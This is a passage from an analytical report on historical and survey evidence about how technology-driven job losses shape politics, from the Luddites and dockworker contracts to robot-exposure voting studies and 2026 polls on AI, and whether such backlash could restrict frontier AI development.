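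Proposals to stop research itself failed. In 1927, the Bishop of Ripon suggested in a sermon to British scientists that people might be no less happy if every physics and chemistry laboratory closed for ten years. No government took up the idea, even when unemployment soared after the 1929 crash.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

American unemployment rose from about 5 percent in the spring of 1960 to 7.1 percent in May 1961, a medium shock. Many people blamed computers and automatic machinery. President Kennedy said in 1962 that the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation replaced workers. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of academics and activists, told President Johnson that machines would soon break the link between work and income. The committee proposed a guaranteed income for everyone.

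Congress responded to concern about automation by funding retraining, through the Manpower Development and Training Act of March 1962, and by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission's February 1966 report, accepted that machines displaced particular workers but attributed the general level of unemployment to weak demand. It recommended public jobs for people who couldn't find work, a minimum income for families and more years of free education, but it did not recommend slowing automation. By then unemployment was below 4 percent, partly because of a large tax cut in 1964 and spending on the Vietnam War, and much of the urgency had gone.

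Neither adoption nor invention suffered. IBM announced the System/360, the computer family that would dominate business computing for years, four months before Congress set up the commission. Productivity grew faster from 1960 to 1973 than in any other period Bakker and colleagues compared. The federal government was also paying for most American research at the time, much of it for the space race and the Cold War. Politicians who worried about automation were still willing to finance the technology behind it, as one would expect from Frey's point about rivalry between states. But the scare was short and ended because jobs came back, so it is weak evidence of what Congress would have done if unemployment had stayed at 7 percent or doubled.

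### Dockworkers, 1960 to 2025

Dockworkers negotiated directly with employers and got more than most displaced workers did. They used to load ships piece by piece. In April 1956, a converted tanker made its first voyage carrying containers, from Newark to Houston, and showed that a crane and a small crew could replace most of that labor.

Compensating West Coast longshoremen sped up the adoption of machines on the docks, because it removed the workers' reason to obstruct it. In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, employers promised the longshoremen's union, led by Harry Bridges, about $5 million a year for five and a half years to pay for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. They also promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen. In return, the employers could bring in machines and drop rules that required more men than a job needed. Marc Levinson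 describes the agreement in *The Box* (2006), a history of the shipping container. Dockworkers in New York later won a guaranteed annual income in exchange for smaller crews.

The East Coast union has since tried to restrict automation. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers, or roughly one in every 3,600 employed Americans, closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They won a 62 percent raise over six years, but the dispute over automation continued. In December President-elect Trump backed the union, writing that the money automation saved was nowhere near the harm it did to American workers. The contract members ratified in February 2025 bans fully automated equipment until 2030 and allows some semi-automated cranes only if employers add workers to work alongside them.

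The dockworkers won because a port is a bottleneck, and closing it for a few days costs other businesses far more than the dockworkers' wages. Most office workers don't have that leverage. If customer-service staff went on strike, their employer might even learn how much of their work AI can do.

The contract also does not restrict invention. Rotterdam opened an automated container terminal in 1993, Chinese ports have built several more, and the companies that design the equipment can keep improving it for customers there. Similarly, William Lee took his stocking frame to France after he was refused a patent in England. The machine later returned, spread through the Midlands, and became the one that the Luddites broke.

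### How long binding rules took

The delay between a shock and the first binding rule varied from a few months to more than four years. These figures depend partly on the choice of starting date, since the croppers' troubles began before 1811 and automated ports existed long before the 2024 strike.

| Case | Start of the count | First binding measure | Delay | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | First attacks, March 1811 | Frame Breaking Act, March 1812 | 12 months | Protected machines |
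| Captain Swing | First riots, August 1830 | Reform Act, June 1832; no new law on machines | 22 months | Widened the vote |
| Great Depression | Stock market crash, October 1929 | National Industrial Recovery Act, June 1933 | 44 months | Allowed limits on machine use and new capacity |
| 1960s scare | Start of recession, April 1960 | Manpower Development and Training Act, March 1962 | 23 months | Paid for retraining |
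| West Coast docks | First container voyage, April 1956 | Contract, October 1960; no law | 54 months | Traded pay and job guarantees for machines |
| East Coast docks | Strike, October 2024 | Contract, February 2025; no law | 5 months | Ruled out full automation |

The Reform Act had many causes, but Caprettini and Voth cite research that traces it partly to the riots. If that is right, job displacement helped change who held political power before it led to any change in the rules about machines.

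Parliament acted fastest when it was defending property. The only law in these cases that restricted machines came after 44 months and a collapse in employment, and it lasted less than two years. Frey's argument explains reasonably well which side the law took, but it explains adoption less well, since farmers gave up threshing machines that the government wanted to protect. It also does not account for invention. Governments sometimes sided with workers against a machine, but in these cases they never tried to stop engineers from designing a better one.

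### Limits of the comparison

Six cases is a small sample, and historians remember these six because people fought. Automatic switching eliminated most American telephone operators' jobs over several decades with little public conflict. Including more episodes like that would make displacement look even less likely to provoke restriction. On the other hand, a technology that rulers suppressed early and completely might have left no record, and Frey's account of the centuries before industrialization suggests some were suppressed this way.

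The workers in the early cases also had almost no say in elections, since few working men could vote before 1832 and most farm laborers couldn't until 1884. They could intimidate local magistrates but couldn't vote out the government that sent the soldiers. People who lost work to industrial robots or Chinese imports in recent decades could vote, so their experience is a better guide to the politics of AI.

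The most important difference is that AI models can help develop new ones. They already write software and assist with research, including AI research, and the revenue from using them helps pay for training the next models. Restricting deployment could therefore slow frontier development, and unrestricted deployment could speed it up. A threshing machine couldn't help anyone design a better one, so when one sat idle in Wiltshire, engineers elsewhere lost only a sale, and rick-burning never slowed engineering in this way. Invention was also harder to police in 1830, when a competent mechanic with a workshop could improve a farm machine. The largest AI training runs need data centers that are easy to locate, and only a few companies can afford them.

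## Job losses, elections and populist movements

Many factory workers have lost their jobs to industrial robots and Chinese imports since the 1990s. Economists and political scientists have compared how many jobs an area stood to lose with how its people voted afterwards. In both Western Europe and the United States, the areas with the most jobs at risk moved to the right, often toward populists, who claim to defend ordinary people against an elite that has betrayed them. But few of the politicians who gained from this tried to restrict automation.

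### Separating cause from coincidence

An area with many robots may vote differently for reasons unrelated to robots. In the United States, such areas already had fewer graduates and higher unemployment. Researchers therefore predict an area's exposure to robots from the industries it specialized in years earlier, instead of just counting the robots there. A town that built cars in 1980 was likely to have many robots by 2015, whatever its politics, because carmakers in general were buying them.

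Researchers also use figures on robots in other countries. French carmakers' robot purchases reflect progress in robotics rather than Michigan's troubles. If votes in Michigan still follow the exposure to robots that foreign purchases would predict, a local coincidence is an unlikely explanation. For imports, researchers count only the growth that came from China's increasing ability to export, and leave out changes in what Americans wanted to buy.

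The method can still mislead if car towns everywhere changed politically for some other reason. Adjusting for education, age, race and the size of local manufacturing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, studied 14 countries between 1993 and 2016, using results from 83 elections and survey answers from about 100,000 voters. To measure each voter's exposure to automation, they estimated which job that person would probably have held in the local labor market of the early 1990s, given their age, sex and education. They then combined how easily machines could do that job with how fast the country was installing robots. They couldn't use current jobs because someone who lost a car plant job to a robot and now cleans a fast-food restaurant would look safe from automation.

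*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) reports that people more exposed to robot adoption were more likely to vote for the radical right, even after accounting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and globalization. According to Bocconi University, where all three researchers work, voters at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to support the radical right than those at the 25th. That is a large gap, because average support in the sample was only about 5 percent. In northern France in 2002, where exposure varied unusually widely, the gap between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points.

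The measure of individual exposure relies on age, sex and education, which influence votes in many ways besides automation, so some of the 3.5 points may have little to do with robots. The regional results in the 2019 version don't have this problem, and they also show nationalist and radical-right parties gaining where robots spread faster.

### Robots, Chinese imports and the 2016 American election

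*Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) tested whether robots had helped elect Donald Trump. It compared the change in the Republican vote share between 2012 and 2016 across 3,108 counties with the growth in robots from 2011 to 2015. In its preferred estimate, each additional robot per thousand workers raised Trump's share by 1.3 percentage points. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure gained about 0.66 more robots per thousand workers than one at the 25th, which corresponds to about 0.9 percentage points of the vote.

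They then recalculated the election as if robot growth had been 95 percent lower. Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and the election with 278 electoral votes. But Pennsylvania flips by only 0.01 percent of the vote, and the result depends on the estimated effect per robot. Without the historical employment data that they used to rule out coincidences, that effect falls to about 0.5 points, which flips only Michigan, and Trump still wins.

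Imports had effects of a similar size on presidential voting. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found that between 2000 and 2016, counties at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese competition shifted toward the Republican candidate by about one point more than counties at the 25th. In a related note, they calculated that Trump would have lost the same three states if imports had grown half as much. He won those states by about 78,000 votes combined, so almost any factor that moved one voter in a hundred could be credited with deciding the election.

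The effect on Congress was larger. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to the House rose by about 12 percentage points more in heavily exposed districts than in lightly exposed ones, even though the Republican share of the vote hardly changed. Republicans seem to have gained votes in competitive districts, while Democrats gained them in uncompetitive ones. Conservative Republicans gained in areas with a non-Hispanic white majority and liberal Democrats gained elsewhere, both largely at the expense of moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

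The reaction was also slow. Chinese imports surged after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but the Republican gains in the House first appeared in 2010, after a deep recession had also angered voters. A nine-year delay would give AI companies time to train many generations of models before voters who lost jobs to the first ones changed the balance in Congress.

### Who got the blame

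Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians*, found that Trump made more visits in November 2016 to areas more exposed to robots, but found no such pattern for Clinton. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with about 0.45 more Trump visits, when the average area got 0.3. Yet in the passage they quote from his speech at a metal recycling plant in Monessen, Pennsylvania, Trump didn't mention machines and accused politicians of "moving our jobs, our wealth and our factories to Mexico and overseas".

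During Trump's first term, the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in January 2017 and put tariffs on steel, aluminum and many Chinese goods in 2018. The administration also tightened immigration rules. In February 2019, Trump signed an executive order to promote American AI research. In Britain, regions more exposed to Chinese competition voted more strongly to leave the European Union, according to research that Autor and colleagues cite. Leaving changed the rules on trade and migration but did not restrict factories' use of robots.

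Populists have sometimes targeted automation directly. Anelli and colleagues note that nationalist platforms in Europe have included taxes on companies that adopt robots, and Trump explicitly cited automation when he backed the dockworkers in 2024. Still, trade and immigration got most of the attention, and research on individual voters helps explain why.

Trade did destroy factory jobs, so voters had some reason to blame it. But people also blame foreigners for job losses that machines cause. In the American National Election Studies, a large survey, workers at higher risk of automation in 2016 were more likely than otherwise similar workers to oppose free trade agreements and immigration. In an experiment that Anelli and colleagues describe, participants chose to lay off more immigrants when a company was cutting jobs because of automation than when it was merely restructuring.

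Telling people about the threat that automation poses to jobs doesn't seem to change their views on trade and immigration. The political scientist Baobao Zhang found this in three studies, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). One reason, according to Wu's *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (2023), is that Americans generally like technology even when they worry about losing work to it. Her survey experiment suggests that they would rather protect domestic workers through policies against outsiders than by restricting the technology.

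Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that people care about who gains from their loss. Foreign workers visibly benefit when a company moves a factory abroad, but no such group stands out when it installs a robot. Autor and colleagues add that the damage from trade was concentrated in particular factory towns, while new technology affected both those towns and wealthy cities, which made it harder to see as the cause.

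Both arguments suggest that AI could attract more blame than robots did. Few voters could name a company that makes industrial robots, but many know OpenAI and its chief executive, and employers now give AI as a reason for layoffs. The gains also go to an identifiable and very rich group. People who blame that group might support measures against the companies that train frontier models, as well as employers that use them.

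If voters blamed foreigners again, frontier development could speed up or slow down. A nationalist government would have reasons to help American AI companies outdo Chinese ones. But tariffs would raise the cost of imported chips and electrical equipment, and tighter immigration rules would keep out some of the researchers those companies want to hire.

### Why compensation didn't win these voters back

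Workers in jobs at risk of automation are more likely than others to want the government to reduce inequality. But Anelli and colleagues found no gain for left-wing parties that promise this in the parts of Western Europe where robots spread, and if anything the mainstream left lost votes there.

They suggest several reasons. Promises of compensation became less believable as governments ran short of money, especially after the 2008 financial crisis. The main left-wing and right-wing parties had also moved closer on welfare, which gave workers less reason to prefer the left. Unions used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties, and robots weakened that connection. Union membership fell in Western European regions with more robots, mainly because jobs moved from unionized industries to others. Stanig told PsyPost that the decline of unions probably at least partly explains why the reaction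 took a right-wing form.

Another possible reason is status. Anelli and colleagues cite work by Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, who found that less educated men saw their standing in society decline between the late 1980s and 2014, and that people who feel they have low status are more likely to support the radical right. Unemployment benefits can replace part of a car worker's pay, but they don't restore the respect that came with the job. When West Coast longshoremen accepted machines in 1960, they received money, and registered workers also kept their jobs and their union.

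This makes benefits a less reliable way to protect AI companies from public anger than the longshoremen's agreement might suggest. But the anger wouldn't necessarily fall on those companies. European voters who were dissatisfied despite the welfare state mostly turned against immigration and the European Union, and firms kept buying robots.

### The two-point conjecture

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political scientist Andy Hall argues that Americans are anxious about AI, but predicts a real backlash only if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. That two-point threshold matches the medium shock.

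The prediction starts from the relationship between unemployment and presidential elections. Recent estimates suggest that each additional point of unemployment costs the president's party about one point of the vote. From the November 2026 rate of 4 percent, this gives:

| Unemployment rate | Additional unemployed people | Predicted loss for the president's party |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.7 million | 1 point |
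| 6 percent (medium shock) | 3.5 million | 2 points |
| 10 percent (large shock, lower end) | 10 million | 6 points |
| 20 percent (large shock, upper end) | 28 million | 16 points |

Hall points out that a two-point swing would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024, but a one-point swing would have been enough too. Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than two points each, so Kamala Harris would have won the election if one voter in a hundred had switched sides there. A modest rise in unemployment can therefore change who governs, but this is not evidence that worry turns into backlash at two points in particular. Hall admits that the number is "obviously arbitrary". He also thinks that unemployment of 10 to 20 percent is far beyond what past elections can predict, so the last two rows of the table are only a linear extrapolation.

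More people would react politically to mass job loss than would lose their jobs. Hall cites research showing that recessions change many more votes than those of the unemployed, partly because voters judge the economy by how people like themselves are doing. A nurse with a secure job might vote differently because her son can't find his first job.

A more serious difficulty is that past unemployment mostly came with weak growth, while AI could put people out of work during a boom. Hall expects voters in that case to be furious at being shut out, and the China shock is a small-scale precedent. But the estimates behind his arithmetic come from periods when most economic measures got worse together. If incomes and share prices kept rising for the majority who still had jobs, the president's party might lose fewer votes than the table shows. The government would also have more tax revenue for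 compensation, and AI companies would have more money for lobbying. After the crash of 1929, by contrast, the financial elite had lost heavily too, which Hall considers one reason the New Deal was possible.

During the automation scare of the early 1960s, a similar rise in unemployment led Congress to fund retraining rather than restrict machines, so Hall's prediction shouldn't be treated as a rule. But those jobs soon came back, and the prediction may hold better for lasting losses. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute don't expect it to be tested soon. They forecast unemployment of about 5 percent, and 6 percent in 2030 even if AI progresses rapidly.

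Hall expects a backlash to bring bans on AI in particular sectors, rules requiring workers' consent to automation, far higher taxes and action against the largest AI companies. Sector bans and consent rules would restrict deployment, while taxes on compute or the breakup of an AI company could directly affect frontier development. He also argues that governments in a crisis adopt proposals that already exist, and these already include moratoria (temporary legal halts) on building data centers. Anger about job losses could therefore lead to limits on compute, even though models already in use caused those losses.

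### Would educated, urban workers react differently?

The robot and trade studies mostly covered factory workers without degrees. AI might first displace programmers and other office workers, who are more likely to have degrees, live in large cities and vote for Democrats. Hall isn't sure that office workers will be displaced first, because complicated jobs combine many tasks, some of which AI may do badly. Simpler jobs could disappear sooner even if AI is less suited to them.

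No election study has observed educated workers as the main losers from a new technology. Researchers who followed the spread of computers in Britain found that educated workers in computer-heavy industries gained from it and became more likely to vote Conservative. The best clue to how they would react to losses comes from exposure to Chinese imports, which pushed different groups in different political directions. If people tend to move further in the political direction they already lean, displaced professionals in big cities would move toward the populist left, as Hall also expects. They would probably find it easier to blame AI than factory workers did to blame robots, since many would have used the software that replaced them.

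Their votes might count for less in national elections than those of factory workers, who were numerous in the closely divided states of the Midwest, whereas California and New York vote for Democrats by wide margins. Additional anger in those two states could gain Democrats votes without gaining them seats, as the China shock did in safe districts. It could still change primaries and state governments. California's government matters for frontier development because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and a state law on how companies train models would apply to them even if Congress did nothing.

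## What surveys and survey experiments show people want

Pollsters can ask people what they want parties to do about technology that displaces workers, whereas election results show only which parties people turned to after losing work. In the fall of 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too quickly and wanted the government to protect workers from it, but hardly anyone named it as the country's main problem. In experiments, researchers have also described job losses to people and asked how governments should respond. Most of the answers concern AI at work, and few concern training more capable models.

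### American opinion in the fall of 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted between September 24 and 28. Sixty-four percent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Seventy-six percent of Democrats said "too quickly", compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

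The pollsters also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many gave that rating to protecting American workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly under half to competing with China. President Trump's main argument against a slowdown, that China would gain an advantage, rests on that last goal. But respondents rated each goal separately, so the results don't show how much of a lead over China they would give up to protect jobs.

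It is hard to tell what would satisfy these respondents. A government could protect workers with retraining, benefits or a rule against replacing staff, none of which would restrict frontier development. Keeping AI under human control relates more directly to frontier development, because much of the fear is about future models that are too capable to control. The answer "too quickly" is ambiguous, since one person may think AI companies build stronger models too often, while another may object to her bank replacing its telephone staff.

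*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the first release of the Axios-CivicScience index, based on online responses from more than 7,300 adults between October 1 and 26. The index combines six questions about AI's effects on quality of life, society, jobs and growth, and about support for AI development and new data centers. It stood at 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Optimists about economic growth outnumbered pessimists by 10 points, but pessimists led by 30.4 points on whether AI would create more jobs. Growth was the only question with a positive balance, so respondents were also more negative than positive about AI development.

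Americans therefore already expect the outcome Hall fears, in which the economy grows while jobs disappear. Other polls also show that most people expect job losses. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether AI would increase, decrease or have no effect on the number of jobs available in the United States, and 65 percent chose "decrease". In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 7 in 10 thought AI would cut jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic.

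Far fewer people expect to lose their own jobs. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that only 27 percent of workers polled by Gallup worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. If the pessimists are right about total job losses, many of those who lose work will have thought they were safe.

Advocacy groups have asked more directly about the most capable systems. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns on these issues, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. An off switch also wouldn't by itself stop a company from training larger models.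 These voters were responding to the danger of the systems, so their answers don't show whether losing a job would make anyone more eager to restrain the systems.

### Worry without salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, and a politician can safely ignore a worry that has none. A good way to measure salience is to let people name any issue they like. Every month, Gallup asks people by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and offers no list of answers. The table shows some results from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

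| Month in 2026 | Computers and technology | Unemployment and jobs | Cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | under 0.5% | 3% | 10% |
| April | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| May | under 0.5% | 1% | 15% |
| June | under 0.5% | 3% | 14% |
| July | under 0.5% | 1% | 11% |
| August | 1% | 2% | 16% |
| September | 1% | 1% | 13% |

The share of people naming technology had not measurably risen since the spring. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults in July, and 1 percent of that sample is about a dozen people, so the changes in this share could easily be chance. Even combined with "unemployment," which some people worried about AI may have answered instead, the share never exceeds about 3 percent. In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership. Some of the 11 percent who said "the economy in general" may also have had AI in mind, but this kind of question can't measure that.

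Questions with a list of issues gave much the same result. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Semafor published a September poll of 1,502 registered voters (Gold, 2026). Half said AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last among 13 issues they said they cared about. The poll was sponsored by a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The organization would presumably have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the low one easier to believe. Voters of both parties also agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI development, but this finding is less informative because few people would choose the billionaires.

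*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in Gallup's polling just before the November midterm elections. AP-NORC also found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Senior congressional staffers had expected this in April. When Punchbowl News asked them to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters, 93 percent included the cost of living and only 6 percent included AI or data centers (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026).

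Even general worry about the speed of AI seems to have stayed flat. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent of respondents held that view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 percent in September. The comparison is rough, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure. Still, opinion hardly seems to have moved, even though Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called for a slower pace at the frontier earlier in September.

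Some people who worry about AI may also feel there is nothing to demand. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. He can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. But he said of the technology, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

The parties have also given such voters little direction. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. In July, 51 percent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. A party could try to win these people over, but it would gain few votes from an issue they rank last.

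This could change quickly. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, while admitting that it was a nonfactor in 2024. Older Gallup figures show that such a rise is at least possible. In October 2007, 22 percent of Americans named an economic issue as the country's most important problem. By June 2008, the share was 65 percent, partly because of fuel prices and falling house prices, although unemployment had risen by less than a percentage point. It reached 86 percent in February 2009, when unemployment was above 8 percent.

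The pandemic had a different effect. Unemployment reached almost 15 percent in April 2020, but in May only 16 percent of Americans named an economic problem, because many named the coronavirus instead. People apparently name what they think is the cause. In a medium shock that looked like an ordinary recession, they would probably name the economy, and AI companies might attract little attention. If people agreed that AI was the cause, the share naming technology in Gallup's table could rise very fast.

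### What people want when AI takes jobs

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a story, so they can attribute differences in the answers to the version people read. This lets them test how people's demands change with the kind of job loss, which they cannot do with an ordinary poll.

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in the United States, South Korea and nine European countries. Fieldwork began in spring 2024, well before the arguments of late 2026 about slowing frontier AI development. The survey measured how strictly people wanted to regulate AI in the workplace under different employment scenarios. Demand for strict rules was highest in scenarios where AI destroyed jobs without increasing firms' profits, and fell sharply in those where AI also created new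 jobs.

Sacchi and Buzzelli's respondents were more tolerant of layoffs that made money for somebody, perhaps because layoffs without any gain looked pointless. This is surprising, because Hall expects voters to be angriest when they are shut out of a boom, and Baccini and colleagues think people care about who gains from their loss. If real voters felt the way these respondents did, pressure for workplace rules would be stronger in a slump, when employers cut staff to survive, than in a boom that enriched AI companies and gave them the most money for training.

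Left-leaning respondents wanted stricter rules than right-leaning ones, but the scenario changed preferences across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters responded as strongly as anyone. The parties that gained votes because of industrial robots in Western Europe campaigned mostly on immigration, so they may have passed up a demand their own voters would have supported.

All these scenarios concerned AI at work, but a separate question covered support for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. A majority supported one in every country, from about 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain. Such an authority could set conditions on new models as well as on their use, but people who support a regulator don't necessarily want it to slow anything down.

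The best evidence on which policies people prefer comes from a November 2023 survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Beatrice Magistro and her coauthors described it in *The Coming AI Backlash*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay with the same title as McGuire's article. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, is the academic version. Each respondent saw four of 81 scenarios in which either AI or offshoring changed employment and prices. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and created 25 percent more jobs in data science. In another, prices stayed the same and a quarter of customer service jobs disappeared.

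Respondents then rated possible government responses from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support). Retraining was the most popular, averaging about 4. Regulation came second, with broad support in all parties, and social spending came third, with much less support among Republicans. Restrictions on immigration averaged 3.4 and restrictions on trade 3.2. Among Republicans, immigration restrictions were the most popular response, at 4.0.

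Regulation's second place matters less for frontier development than it seems to, because the survey described it as regulation of the shock in the scenario, which for AI meant its deployment. The *Foreign Affairs* essay recommends rules on transparency about automated decisions, human oversight where the stakes are high, and liability for harm. It predicts that such rules would slow the most disruptive uses without stifling innovation. It also says that "almost no one favors slowing the pace of AI itself", but gives no figure.

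That claim and the 2026 finding that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly can both be true. Someone may think a technology is moving too fast and still prefer retraining to a law limiting its pace, especially if they doubt the law would work. Opinion may also have hardened in the nearly three years between the two surveys.

Some people seem to prefer delaying job loss to adapting to it. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* groups 6,056 American and Canadian respondents by their beliefs about who wins and loses from AI. A significant portion see AI as a threat that harms consumers and replaces workers' skills instead of complementing them. These respondents are more likely to support policies that delay job loss over policies that help workers adapt. The study doesn't show that the belief causes the preference. If the belief does cause it, layoffs that convinced more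 people AI is a threat would shift demand from compensation toward restriction. But the restrictions would most likely apply to AI deployment, which causes the job losses.

Governments might also fail to deliver the retraining that people want most. Magistro and her coauthors argue that those who stand to gain from a new technology have reason to promise compensation while they need political support for it, but no longer need to keep the promise once the technology is in place. Politicians who fail to deliver retraining may lose votes, however. The essay cites work by the political economist Yotam Margalit, who found that during George W. Bush's presidency the incumbent party did better in counties where more of the laid-off workers qualified for retraining. This is more encouraging than the European finding that promises of redistribution brought left-wing parties no gains. The results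 may differ because the American workers actually qualified for retraining.

### Warnings, trade-offs and the value of work

Few experiments have tested how people react to the prospect of more capable AI. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran one with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarizes it. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in a wide range of professions, from software engineering to nursing, each with a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no forecast. All participants then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, and rated their worry and their support for several policies.

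Taken together, the forecasts made people slightly more worried, but only the one for 2060 had a statistically significant effect by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable. The forecasts hardly changed support for policies. These included retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation, which all concern deployment or compensation, and more funding for AI research, which is closer to frontier development.

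This counts against the idea that warnings alone could produce a backlash before job losses arrive. It is weaker evidence about what happens afterward, because nobody can dismiss a layoff notice as hype, as a reader in early 2024 could easily dismiss a forecast for 2026.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied how people weigh innovation against safety. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, relied on either governments or private companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. This method, called a conjoint experiment, varies several features at once so that researchers can measure how much each one affects people's choices.

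Putting safety ahead of innovation had the largest effect, making people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Safety-first proposals therefore won about 56 percent of the time and innovation-first ones about 44 percent. This preference is clear but modest for anyone hoping to build a movement on it. The United States was among the countries where it was strongest. It was weakest in China, where the result could have been due to chance.

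The proposals concerned AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, so people were again judging uses of AI rather than the training of new models. Respondents had to give up some innovation to get safety, which makes their answers more informative than AP-NORC's separate ratings. But Lundgren and Tallberg didn't vary the number of jobs lost. Support for regulating AI didn't differ significantly by occupation, so as of late 2025 there was no sign that workers in threatened jobs were leading the demand for rules.

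For AI in the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between government regulation and self-regulation by companies. People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. A cap on training in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. It would work much better as an agreement between the United States and China, but people in those two countries seem the least interested in one.

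Many respondents in all these studies would accept compensation instead of restriction. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) tested how far compensation could go by surveying 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, an AI developer where Jacobs works, supported the study. About a quarter of workers valued pay and benefits most in their jobs, while a third valued the work for its own sake, 23 percent the company of other people and 17 percent the status.

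Most people said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. A fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of their salary, and this share was about the same among people with low, middle and high incomes. People who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would quit for less, perhaps because they expected to lose it anyway. Jacobs cautions that pessimism could instead explain both, if pessimistic people settle for less and also expect the worst. A basic income that replaced every lost dollar would still leave a substantial minority feeling worse off.

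People who value more than pay in their work might also react more strongly against the political system. Workers who cared mostly about pay were the most negative about AI's political effects to begin with. But among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, belief that the system is "rigged" rose most steeply in those who valued purpose, companionship or status. These attitudes could help a populist party, but they aren't a demand for limits on using AI at work or on developing it.

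None of these studies combines a description of mass job loss with a proposal to limit the training of more capable models, so the idea that displaced workers would support such a limit is an inference. It assumes that people who want rules for their employer's software would also want rules for the company that makes it.

### Would people react to real job loss in the same way?

People may react less strongly to hypothetical job loss than to the real thing. Reading about disappearing customer service jobs is unlikely to make someone as angry as losing one and spending months on unanswered applications. Survey respondents also answer alone, but in a real wave of layoffs they would hear from neighbors in the same position, and from unions and politicians blaming someone for the losses. Most workers don't currently expect to lose their own jobs, so today's polls don't capture much of the personal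 anger that displacement could cause.

Support may also be weaker in practice than in surveys, where people don't have to give anything up to back a policy. In Magistro's study, even the least popular policy response averaged above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that many people were willing to support almost anything that might help. Their support might fall if regulation made services more expensive or retraining raised taxes.

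Researchers in these experiments also tell people that AI caused the layoffs, which removes any doubt about the cause. Outside the experiments, even economists disagree about the cause, as they do about the missing white-collar jobs. Workers who lost out to robots often blamed foreigners, and a laid-off accountant might just as plausibly blame high interest rates or the president.

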